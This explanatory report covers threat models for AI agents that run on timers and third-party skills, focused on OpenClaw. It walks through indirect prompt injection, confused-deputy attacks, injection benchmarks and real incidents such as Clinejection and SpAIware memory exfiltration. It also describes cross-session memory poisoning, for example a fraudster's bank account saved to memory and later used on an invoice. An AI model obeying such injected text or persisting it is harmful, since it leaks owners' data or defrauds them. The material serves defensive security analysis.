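# Threat models for AI agents that run scheduled background tasks and third-party code

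## Background agents, third-party code and threat models

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads text, requests an action such as opening a file or sending a message, receives the result, and continues until the task is done. Some agents now run in the background, where a timer starts them while their owner (the person or organisation whose accounts, files and permissions the agent uses) is away. They keep notes between runs, and they follow instructions and run code that strangers have published. All of this gives outsiders ways to influence what the agent does. A threat model sets out who might attack a system, what they can reach, and what the system has to protect.

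The best-known background agent is OpenClaw, a free, open-source assistant that people run on their own machines. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released it in November 2025 under another name, and by early March 2026 it had 247,000 stars on GitHub. Imitators followed within weeks. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares these agents and finds that they share the same core features of lasting memory, tools that act on the outside world, and a connection to messaging apps.

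### The agent loop

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. Engineers call the software around it the harness. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka defines the harness as the scaffold that manages context, tool use, prompts, state and control flow.

A turn of the loop starts when a message arrives. The harness gathers everything the model should see and sends it in a single call. The model either writes a reply or requests a tool call, a structured request to run a particular tool with particular parameters. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the harness intercepts and executes this request. The harness then adds the result to the text and calls the model again. When the model replies without requesting another tool, the turn ends and the harness saves a transcript. OpenClaw's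 *Agent loop* gives the same order: intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming of the reply, and persistence.

The context window is the text a model can read in one call, and it has a maximum length. In an agent, it holds the harness's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, the results of earlier tool calls and file contents. The owner's request and a web page the agent has just fetched are both text in the same window. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, where an attacker places instructions in content the agent will read.

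A session is one bounded run of an agent. When it ends, the harness discards or summarises the conversation history. Zhang and colleagues describe an OpenClaw session as continuing until it is reset, either by the owner or by a rule such as a daily or idle reset. If the context window fills up before then, the harness replaces the older turns with a summary. Persistent state is whatever survives a session and can reach a later one, and a background agent has a lot of it.

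### OpenClaw's files, channels and timer

Most of OpenClaw's persistent state that an owner would recognise is stored as plain text files in one folder, the workspace. The table follows the *Agent workspace* page of OpenClaw's documentation, except for the last row, which comes from an earlier version of that page.

| File or folder | Contents | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, including how to use memory | Every session |
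| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences, relationships and current projects | Every session |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts, decisions and short summaries | The main private session, not group chats |
| memory/ | A log file for each day | Today's and yesterday's at the start of a session, by recommendation |
| skills/ | Skills for this workspace | When the harness prepares a run |
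| HEARTBEAT.md (retired) | A checklist for periodic runs | Heartbeat runs, and some ordinary ones |

The agent can both read and edit these files. It writes to memory when the owner asks, and sometimes unprompted. Zhang and colleagues describe a step in some configurations where a language model decides what to save to long-term memory before the harness compresses a conversation. A sentence the model writes into SOUL.md or MEMORY.md can therefore later become part of its instructions or background knowledge. The workspace is only the default working directory, and OpenClaw warns that the agent's tools can reach files elsewhere on the machine unless the owner turns on sandboxing (running the tools in a restricted environment).

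The owner talks to the agent through WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord, Slack or a similar app. A long-running program called the Gateway connects these apps to the agent. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, scheduled jobs also run inside the Gateway process, not inside the model, and their definitions are stored in a database, so they survive a restart. Deleting the conversation where the owner set up a job does not delete the job, and OpenClaw displays a warning about this when the conversation is deleted.

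Owners can write schedules themselves, but often the agent proposes them. When an owner has asked for much the same job several times, the model is instructed to offer a schedule, restate it in plain words, create the job once the owner agrees, and then run it once as a visible test. OpenClaw describes this procedure as guidance to the model and says that tool policy and approvals still govern the actions. A schedule entry is therefore also persistent state that an agent with the right tool can write.

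A heartbeat is a periodic scheduled run in which the agent checks a standing list of tasks. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes the original design, in which the Gateway woke the agent every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some Anthropic logins). It sent a fixed prompt telling the model to read HEARTBEAT.md and follow it strictly. A typical checklist had the agent scan the inbox for anything urgent. If nothing needed attention, the model replied with the token HEARTBEAT_OK and the Gateway dropped the reply, so the owner saw nothing. By default, these runs took place in the main session, which also held the owner's chat.

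Current releases no longer read HEARTBEAT.md. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, setup now creates an ordinary scheduled job named "Proactive check", which still runs every 30 minutes by default and still uses the main conversation. The checklist has moved into "scratch", a private note attached to the job, which the agent can read and update during its own runs. Much of the old exposure therefore seems likely to remain, but measurements of the old design, such as Zhang and colleagues' experiments on the version of January 24, 2026, may not carry over unchanged.

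### Skills, plugins and tool servers

Third-party material enters an agent in several forms, and they differ in how directly their authors can act.

A skill is an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent follows to do a task. In OpenClaw, it is a folder containing a SKILL.md file. The harness puts skill text into the prompt when it prepares a run, so a skill's author writes part of the model's input. If two skills share a name, OpenClaw uses the one in the workspace, even if the other came with OpenClaw.

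A plugin is program code that runs inside the Gateway, so it can act without getting the model to follow instructions. Judging by the attachment points listed in OpenClaw's documentation, a plugin can add text to the system prompt, intercept a tool call's parameters or result, cancel an outgoing message, or answer in the model's place.

A tool server is an external program that offers tools to an agent, commonly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The harness gets a list of tools from the server, shows the model their names and descriptions, and forwards the model's calls. The server may run on the owner's machine or on somebody else's. If it runs on somebody else's, its operator can change how it behaves without the owner installing anything new.

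People find such packages in a registry, a public download site. OpenClaw's registry for skills is ClawHub, and two of the third-party skills listed there deal directly with the files in the table above. *Heartbeat*, a skill for designing HEARTBEAT.md files, passed the registry's audits. *Agent Memory Architecture* gives an agent instructions for setting up SOUL.md, USER.md, AGENTS.md and related files. The registry flagged it for "sensitive or high-impact capabilities" and advised users to review the scan results before use, but the page still showed the one-line install command. Such a flag is not evidence of malice, because a skill for organising an agent's memory needs access to that memory. This makes it hard to tell a well-meant skill from a hostile one by its capabilities alone.

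### Runs without a user present

A user who is watching can refuse an action. Timers remove the watching, so it matters what an agent may do before anyone approves.

According to OpenClaw's *Automation payloads*, the tools a job can use depend on who created it. If an authenticated operator creates a job and names no tools, the job itself sets no limit on which tools the agent may use. If the agent creates the job, the job gets at most the tools the agent had at the time, and the agent cannot widen the list later. When a run needs approval for a shell command, the Gateway sends a request to the owner's connected devices and the run waits. If the owner answers "Always allow", that answer creates a standing grant that lets later runs of that job proceed without a new request. Only an administrator can create jobs that run a shell command without a model, and the agent's approval rules do not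 apply to those jobs.

OpenClaw also relies on written advice in its default template, which tells the agent to confirm destructive or irreversible actions that the user did not request. A model might not follow this advice, since it is only text in the context window. The advice also fits poorly with isolated scheduled runs, whose instructions state that no one is present to clarify or approve.

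The large AI companies also offer scheduled runs. Claude Tag, a product in public beta, puts Anthropic's model Claude into a team's chat channels, where members can give it standing work. Anthropic's *Set up routines* defines a routine as a job that runs on a schedule, such as watching a channel or following a pull request (a proposed change to a code base). In one sample job, Claude reads the open threads every weekday at nine, checks the linked tickets and posts a status line for each. Anthropic says a routine uses the channel's connections "with the same permissions as a typed request". So any action Claude may take immediately when a colleague types a request, it may presumably also take in a scheduled run without anyone prompting it.

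Hermes, an agent from the AI company Nous Research, has two kinds of timer. According to the company's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, a heartbeat runs inside the current conversation with its full context, while a cron job (the Unix term for a scheduled task) gets a fresh session each time. The harness inserts the heartbeat as a plain message in the user's role, so the model receives the timer's prompt in the same form as something its owner typed. OpenClaw's original heartbeat worked the same way.

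### The parts of a threat model

Security engineers write a threat model before arguing about defences, because a defence can only be judged against a particular adversary. They start by listing the assets worth protecting: data that should stay secret, records that should stay accurate, money, and the ability to keep working. They then describe the adversary, including what the adversary wants, which parts of the system they can touch, what they know, and what resources they have. A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parties trusted to different degrees, and attacks tend to cross at least one. Finally, the engineers state which attacks are out of scope, meaning they will not try to stop them.

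Much of the disagreement about whether a system is secure stems from the last part. If a vendor excludes malicious plugins from its threat model and a researcher demonstrates an attack using one, the vendor may call the software secure and the researcher may call it insecure, and both may be correct.

Suppose an owner tells an OpenClaw agent to read the new email every morning at seven and send a summary by Telegram. The owner connected the account by following a setup guide from the chipmaker Qualcomm (2026), which has users switch on six Google interfaces (Gmail, Calendar, Drive, contacts, Sheets and Docs). At sign-in, the owner gave the agent permission to read and write in all six. The job needs much less access. *Google OAuth scopes*, a guide from Nylas, which sells email connections to developers, lists a single read-only Gmail permission for an app that only reads an inbox.

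The first asset is the mailbox. Besides ordinary messages, it receives password-reset links and login codes, so anyone who can read it can often get into other accounts. The files in Drive and on the owner's machine are also assets, as is the owner's reputation, since the agent can send mail from the owner's address. The accuracy of the summary and the agent's persistent state are assets that are easier to miss. The owner will act on the summary without opening the original messages, and a changed memory file or an extra schedule entry would affect every later morning's run.

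The adversary is a fraudster who knows the owner's email address and needs almost no other access. The fraudster can send any number of messages, choose their wording, subject line and displayed sender name, and time them to arrive before seven. Because OpenClaw's code is public, they can also study its default prompts and test the attack on their own copy. They cannot log in to the owner's accounts, edit the workspace, or see what the agent writes unless the agent sends it to them.

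A message from this person crosses five trust boundaries. First, the mail provider accepts it from the open internet, perhaps after checking for spam and forged domains. Second, at seven, the harness copies its text into the context window, next to the owner's instructions. Third, the model's output becomes a tool call, and the harness decides whether policy allows it. Fourth, some of what the model read may pass into MEMORY.md and from there into other sessions. Fifth, the summary goes to the owner, who trusts it more than an email from a stranger. Only the first and third boundaries have a conventional software check, and the third check covers which tool the model is calling but not whose instructions led to the call.

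The owner might reasonably leave out of scope a thief who already controls the laptop, a break-in at Google, or tampering by the company that supplies the model, since each would defeat the owner even without the agent. Malicious skills are harder to exclude. If the owner installed a skill from ClawHub to format the summaries, its author is a second adversary, who can put text in the prompt every morning without having to send an email and can perhaps run a script on the machine.

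Changing the agent's permissions changes the threat model even when the fraudster stays the same. For agents that run when new mail arrives, OpenClaw's *Gmail PubSub triggers* recommends a separate reader agent. It has no access to the main workspace, no file, shell, browser or scheduling tools, and a fresh sandbox for each message. Its prompt presents the email as untrusted data. The fraudster's message can still make this reader produce a false summary, but it can hardly make it send mail or add a scheduled task. The owner has to configure the reader agent; otherwise, OpenClaw hands Gmail events to the default agent, with whatever tools and workspace that agent has.

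### The confused deputy

The fraudster in this example doesn't have permission to read the owner's files, but the agent does. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, after Norm Hardy's 1988 note *The Confused Deputy*.

Hardy's case came from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler there on their own code. The compiler also collected statistics about its use, so the operators gave it permission to write files in its home directory, where the statistics were stored. The system's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output destroyed the billing records.

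The compiler had the right to access that file for a different purpose, and it used that right on behalf of a customer who had none. This made it a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that it can be led to use for someone who lacks it. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler held authority from both the operators and the customer, and could not specify which it was using when it opened a file. He favoured a design in which a customer who names a file must also hand over the right to write to it. Engineers call such a transferable right a capability.

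The inbox agent fits the pattern closely. The owner's login tokens correspond to the compiler's permission, and the fraudster's email to the file name. If the email leads the model to forward a document from Drive, Google receives a valid request from the owner's account. Google's permission check passes, as the operating system's did, because the agent acts under the owner's identity and nothing in the request shows that a stranger prompted it.

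The agent is harder to protect than the compiler in one respect. Hardy's customer supplied a file name in a slot meant for file names, so a programmer could have added a check there. An email has no such slot, so the model has to work out from the wording which sentences come from its owner and which are material to summarise. Hardy's remedy still helps, since nobody can use an agent to send mail if it holds only the right to read it. It helps less when the job requires both reading and sending.

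Some attacks on an agent don't involve a confused deputy. When a malicious plugin runs inside the Gateway, or a malicious skill's script runs on the owner's machine, the attacker's own code has the authority to act, so nobody has to mislead the model. Making the model perfectly resistant to deceptive email would not prevent these attacks.

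## Prompt injection within a single session

An outsider who wants to misuse an agent's authority usually has to do it through text. In the simplest version, the agent reads something the attacker wrote and acts on it within the same session. Most published tests measure this case, and attacks that use memory or timers build on it.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022. At the time, a typical application put a developer's fixed instruction before whatever the user typed. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types something that leads the model to ignore or reveal the developer's instruction. This mostly harms the developer.

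In indirect prompt injection, the attacker targets users by planting instructions in a web page, document or email and waiting for their agents to read it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman et al., 2026) points out that this takes no extra effort per victim, because one poisoned page can affect everyone whose application retrieves it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report published with the model) gives the example of an email containing hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, and every agent that summarises it is at risk. The hidden text can be the same colour as the background, or use characters that the mail program doesn't display but the model still receives. Images and audio can also contain instructions.

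Jailbreaking means getting a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as helping to build a weapon. People often confuse it with injection, partly because one message can do both. Brodt and colleagues treat them as separate steps, in which injection gets the attacker's instructions into the context window and jailbreaking overcomes the model's refusal to carry them out. Many attacks on agents don't need a jailbreak. The owner might well ask an agent to forward a document, and the same request is harmful only because it comes from an attacker. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore gives limited protection against injection.

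### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The harness adds special markers to show where the system prompt ends and where a user's message or a tool result begins, and developers train models to give tool results less authority than the owner's request. But these markers are also tokens in the sequence, and following them is only a tendency the model learned in training. All the tokens go through the same computation, and no separate component carries out the instructions and leaves the data alone. A well-worded email can therefore influence the model's next action, just as the owner's request for a summary does.

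A blanket rule to ignore instructions in data wouldn't work well either. If the owner asks the agent to deal with the morning's email, and a colleague has written to ask for an invoice by Friday, a useful agent acts on that request. To decide which requests deserve action, the model has to judge who sent them and what the owner would want, and much of its evidence is text the sender wrote.

### The comparison with SQL injection

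Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on databases. Many websites use the language SQL to query their databases. A carelessly written program builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into the text of a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL into a surname box can get the database to run it. In both attacks, a program joins trusted instructions to untrusted data and passes the result to a system that interprets it all together.

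Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by using parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately. The database settles the structure of the command before it uses the input, so nothing a visitor types can become a command. The programmer doesn't have to recognise or anticipate particular attacks.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no inherent separation between instructions and data. Inside a model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", and the usual defences try to add that separation. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He worries that the comparison may lead experienced web developers to assume a similar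 fix exists. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after developers had spent years building websites on unprotected databases, and he fears AI will follow the same pattern.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer could have fixed Hardy's compiler, but David C advises developers to assume that an attacker can confuse a language model. He also advises them to use ordinary software checks to limit what the model can do, and to choose another technology if they can't accept the remaining risk.

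Brodt and colleagues also reject the comparison, but because the consequences differ. They argue that SQL injection is usually confined to a database, while prompt injection can reach anything the application has permission to do. They add that SQL injection produces the same result each time for the same input, whereas a prompt injection that fails on one run may succeed on the next. They somewhat understate SQL injection, which, as David C notes, can let an attacker run code on the database server. Because the results of prompt injection vary between runs, a developer learns very little from one failed attack, so researchers measure resistance to injection as a rate.

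David C's argument is about guarantees, so it is compatible with attack success rates falling a long way. A parameterised query blocks injection however many times an attacker tries. A model that resists 99% of attacks may be good enough for some jobs and useless for others, depending on how many attempts an attacker gets and how much damage one success would do.

### The usual assumptions

Most injection tests share four assumptions:

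- The attacker controls some of the content the agent reads, but not the owner's instructions, the harness or the model.
- The injected text takes effect in the session that reads it.
- A user started the task.
- The installed tools are honest. An email tool may deliver a hostile message, but it delivers the message faithfully and its own description is true.

Under these assumptions, the fraudster's email arrives before seven, the agent reads it at seven, and a few minutes later the agent has either forwarded a document or not. If it hasn't, that email is no longer a danger. The attack is convenient to study because a researcher can start a session, insert the text, check the outcome and reset everything.

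The second assumption still allows some delay. Brodt and colleagues describe injections that tell an agent to act only after the user says something ordinary, such as "thanks". Attackers use the delay to get around designs that restrict the agent immediately after it reads untrusted material. Text that the agent saves to a memory file and acts on in a later session falls outside the baseline.

The inbox job already breaks the third assumption, because a timer starts it and no user is watching.

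### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Nobody can guarantee that a model will resist every injection, so it helps to consider what a successful one could do. Two well-known tests assess this from the agent's configuration alone, without predicting the model's behavior.

Willison proposed one of them in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). His three ingredients are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the owner's secrets and send them out. The theft fails if any one ingredient is missing. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, had all three in 2025. That year, researchers at Aim Labs showed that a crafted email could lead it to disclose private information without the victim clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers.

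Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. If a job needs all three, Meta says the agent should not act autonomously and needs supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

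The table applies both tests to the morning-inbox agent, first with the broad permissions from the Qualcomm guide and then with narrower ones.

| Configuration | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write access to six Google services | All three ingredients | Three properties, so supervision needed |
| Read-only Gmail, with a plain-text summary sent only to the owner | No external channel | Two properties, so allowed |
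| The same, plus a web browser | All three ingredients | Three properties, so supervision needed |
| Permission to read and delete mail, with no sending or browsing | No external channel | Three properties, so supervision needed |

An agent with a browser can leak private text by putting it in the address of a page it requests, since whoever runs the site receives that address. Links in the summary can cause a similar leak because some messaging apps fetch a preview of a link before anyone clicks it. The second configuration therefore specifies plain text.

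The two tests differ in the last row. An agent that can delete mail but not send it passes Willison's test because it can't leak anything, but a fraudster could still make it delete the owner's messages.

Passing both tests doesn't make a configuration safe. Even if the agent has read-only access, the fraudster can still try to make it write a false summary, perhaps one with a fake request from the owner's bank to call a certain number. Willison has also objected that the Rule of Two lets an agent combine untrusted input with the power to change things, which can do harm even without private data. Meta also counts the properties per session, which works only if nothing harmful carries over from one session to the next.

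David C quotes a stricter principle, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger who emails the owner has no right to read the other messages in the inbox or send mail as the owner. An agent reading the stranger's email would lose both rights, so it would have to handle each message separately. OpenClaw's recommended reader agent, which starts afresh for each email, comes fairly close to this.

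### How benchmarks score an attack

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo*, a benchmark that many later ones resemble. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank, each with working tools and invented data. It combines 97 ordinary user tasks, such as finding an appointment or paying a bill, with attacker goals to make 629 security tests.

In each test, the agent receives a user's task, and one of its tools returns data containing an injection. When the run ends, ordinary program code checks whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker's goal came about in the simulated world, for example whether money reached the attacker's account. The attack's success can therefore be scored without interpreting the model's wording.

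This gives three scores: how often the agent completes tasks without an attack, how often it completes them under attack, and how often the attacker's goal is met (the attack success rate). The first two are needed because an agent that refuses to do anything would have an attack success rate of zero.

AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed texts, and a defence can do well against them because its designers knew what to expect. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and revises the attack after each attempt. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They used automated search, training methods and human testers, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. In the original evaluations, attack success rates had been near zero for most of the defences.

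Recent models show a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks for jailbreaks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 that covered 7,826 harmful requests. The models almost completely resisted fixed disguises of a request, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted over repeated attempts. The rates don't transfer to prompt injection, which is a different kind of attack, but any benchmark that replays old attacks could similarly understate a model's vulnerability.

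One such benchmark, run by the security firm Gray Swan, now supplies some of the most-quoted injection results. Gray Swan built it with help from model developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, competitors in public contests wrote attacks against leading models, and Gray Swan kept 1,804 that worked well across several models. The benchmark replays these attacks in 37 scenarios involving coding, tool use and control of a computer screen.

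Models that were targets in the contests tend to score worse because competitors tailored attacks to them. Anthropic therefore reports only models that were not targets, which makes the comparison between models fairer. The published rates therefore measure how well attacks written for other models work on the reported ones, and a determined attacker working on the model itself would probably succeed more often.

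### Why the number of attempts matters

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the attack budget, the number of attempts the attacker gets. In an earlier Gray Swan test, one strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred.

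If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 4.7%, that gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rate is close to this for ten attempts but far lower for a hundred. Some situations are probably easy to exploit while others resist nearly every attempt, so each additional attempt helps less. Even so, a hundred attempts raised the attacker's chance of success from about 5% to more than 50%.

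The fraudster in the inbox example could make fifteen attempts in about two weeks by sending one email a day. Adapting the attack is harder without seeing the agent's responses, but it helps to rehearse on a private copy of OpenClaw, ideally running the same model. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, but attempts made on a private copy don't appear in the owner's logs.

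### Results from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

The developers publish different measurements, so the rows in this table shouldn't be ranked against one another.

| Model | Test | Attack budget | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding in a constrained environment | 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Control of a graphical screen, no safeguards | 1 attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
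| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026 update) | Direct injection through chat | Rate per attack | About 0.05% | TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) |

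Anthropic's results improved quickly during 2026. Opus 5's 2.0% on the Gray Swan benchmark is down from 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The Opus 5 *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) is dated July 24, and the company has released stronger models since. Anthropic reports in the Fable 5.1 card that the model matched or improved on Fable 5 in every injection test. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the injection section of its system card.

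A zero in the table means that none of the attacks Anthropic tried succeeded. A new attack might still succeed, and the results also depend on the setting. In the Opus 4.6 rows, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts in one coding environment, but attacks succeeded most of the time when the model controlled a screen. An owner therefore can't apply the best number from a system card to a personal agent with different tools.

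These scores also do not always measure the model alone. For the Gray Swan test of Fable 5.1, Anthropic left its standard blocking classifiers on, and in some scenarios they redirected the request to Opus 4.8. Many Anthropic products add further checks. One scans tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, and another, in the coding product Claude Code, blocks dangerous tool calls before they run. Anthropic argues that an attacker would have to defeat both. A Claude model run inside OpenClaw may not have these product-level checks.

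OpenAI's figures also vary with the route of attack. The 0.05% in the table is for attacks that OpenAI generated with its automated attacker, GPT-Red, and typed directly into chat. TechRepublic reports higher success rates when attacks came through tools and outside content, as they would for the inbox agent. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, the original system card from June gave GPT-5.6 Sol a robustness score of 1.000 for connectors (links to outside services) and 0.910 for function calling, which a model uses to request tools. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, about one in eleven function-calling attacks succeeded. OpenAI describes its later model GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this claim is only relative and doesn't specify an attack budget.

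Google's models are harder to compare because, VentureBeat found, the Gemini 3 model card gave only relative improvements over earlier models. The table therefore has no absolute success rate or attack budget for Gemini 3. The outside evidence on the newer Gemini 4 Carbon comes from PromptArmor, which has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *FrontierBreach* benchmark tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and the company describes it as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on that model. If that is right, Gemini 4 Carbon is vulnerable even though attacks on it would have a zero success rate on the other known benchmarks.

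The average can also hide how the risk is distributed. Suppose a fraudster sends 15 emails to each of a thousand owners with identical agents. If the 2.0% rate for Opus 5 carries over, that suggests about 20 victims. But if the successes are concentrated in a few kinds of task, the attack might work on almost every agent doing one task and almost none doing another, so an owner would want to know on which tasks the attacks succeeded.

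### Injection outside the laboratory

Researchers still carry out most of the well-documented injections against real products. In 2026, Aonan Guan and the Johns Hopkins researchers Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong hijacked three coding agents through ordinary content on GitHub. infosecge's *Comment and Control* lists the targets as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. The researchers needed no server of their own, so blocking connections to unfamiliar addresses would not have stopped them. Brodt and colleagues analyse 36 studies and incidents, but these mix demonstrations with real attacks, so they can't show how often criminals succeed.

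There is some evidence that criminals are attempting prompt injection. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, reported in *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) that it had found live web pages with hidden instructions for AI systems. One page was a scam advertisement with text meant to get it past an AI reviewer. Such pages show what their makers intended but give little evidence of whether any agent obeyed.

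The developers of Cline, an AI coding tool, had a Claude-based agent sort new problem reports on GitHub. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan published *Clinejection*, which showed that an attacker could inject instructions into this agent through a report's title and then steal the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. About a week later, an unknown person used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version, which installed OpenClaw on the machines of developers who downloaded it. The thief probably used the weakness Khan had described. OpenClaw is not malicious, so the direct damage was small, but the thief could have used the same access to install almost anything. Cline's agent ran automatically whenever a stranger filed a report, so the attacker didn't have to wait for a user to start a task.

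## Injected content that outlives its session

An injection that does nothing in the session that reads it can still succeed later if the agent saves part of it. Suppose the fraudster's seven o'clock email looks like a notice from the owner's accountant and gives a new bank account for incoming payments. The morning session can read mail but not send it, and the agent may save the new account in MEMORY.md. That afternoon, the owner opens a session that can send mail and asks the agent to invoice a client. The agent reads its memory file and puts the fraudster's account on the invoice.

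Each of these sessions could pass Meta's Rule of Two, because only the morning session seems to handle untrusted text and only the afternoon session can send mail. An owner would notice the problem only if they counted a write to memory as a change of state or treated the memory file itself as untrusted.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, call this cross-session stored prompt injection (XSPI). They define it as an attacker's influence that enters in one session, persists in the system's state, enters the context window of a later session, and changes the model's output or actions there in the way the attacker wanted. A malicious note doesn't qualify if no later session reads it, or if the model reads it and ignores it.

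### The four stages

Xie and colleagues divide the attack into injection, persistence, incorporation and activation, all of which must succeed for the attack to work. In the invoice example, injection happens when the agent reads the email, and persistence when it writes the account number to MEMORY.md. Incorporation happens when the harness puts that file into the afternoon session's context window, and activation when the model uses the number on the invoice.

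The attacker in this model has no special access. They can't edit the memory file, change the harness or force a later session to load anything, so they depend on the agent to save the text during its normal work. They don't need to know what the owner will ask for later or be present when the later session runs. A message from the owner or a timer can start that session.

The saved text doesn't have to match the original for the attack to succeed. An agent may shorten a long email to a single line in its notes, and that line is enough if it has the intended effect. This makes cleanup harder, because deleting the email leaves the note in place, and searching the memory for the email's wording may find nothing.

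An attacker's text can cross sessions in this way whether it arrives through direct or indirect injection. XSPI describes how long the text's influence lasts.

### Stored scripts, memory poisoning and backdoors

Xie and colleagues took the idea from stored cross-site scripting, an attack on websites. An attacker posts a comment containing code, and a carelessly written site saves it with the other comments. When another visitor opens the page, possibly weeks later, their browser runs the code as if the site's owners had written it. A saved memory works similarly, since the later session receives it from the agent's own files rather than from a stranger's email.

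The comparison has the same limits as the one with SQL injection. Web developers can encode saved comments so that the browser displays them without running them, but David C's argument implies that a memory file can't get equivalent protection.

People often use the term memory poisoning for the same attacks. Microsoft (2026) defines it as an outsider injecting unauthorised instructions or "facts" into an AI assistant's memory. This definition only partly overlaps with XSPI, which covers the whole sequence from entry to effect. An attacker who breaks into a database and edits the agent's memories has poisoned them, but this isn't XSPI, because the attacker wrote to the store directly. An attacker can also carry out XSPI through a project file or a calendar entry without touching the agent's memory.

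A training-time backdoor also lies dormant until something triggers it, but the unwanted behaviour is in the model's parameters, put there by an attacker who tampered with the training data or process. Every copy of that model has the backdoor, and deleting an agent's files doesn't remove it. A stored injection leaves the model unchanged and affects only agents that read the corrupted state. The owner can remove it by finding and deleting every copy of the text.

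### Attacks on chatbot memory

The first well-known demonstrations targeted ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced its memory feature in February 2024 and extended it to most users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). The model used a tool to save short facts about the user, and the harness added them to the system prompt of each new chat.

In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that outside content could get ChatGPT to use its memory tool. *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes three routes. When a user referred to a Google document containing instructions, ChatGPT saved each bullet point as a separate memory, and a new chat then used them. An uploaded image also worked. Web pages were harder because ChatGPT at first refused to call the memory tool while browsing, and Rehberger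 got around this only some of the time. ChatGPT showed a "Memory updated" notice, so an attentive user could have caught the change.

OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. He disagreed, since an outsider could alter or delete information that affected all of a user's future chats. In June he sent OpenAI a demonstration of more obvious harm, which he later described in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. A web page planted a memory that told ChatGPT to load an invisible image from the attacker's server and include the user's messages in the image's address. Every new chat contained the memory, so messages from those chats leaked too.

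The attack combined an image leak with the ability of web pages and documents to write memories. Rehberger had reported the leak in April 2023, and OpenAI had partly fixed it in the web version of ChatGPT, but the newer macOS app was still vulnerable. OpenAI closed the leak in that app in September 2024 but did not stop web pages and documents from writing memories, so an attacker could still plant false information that would appear in later chats.

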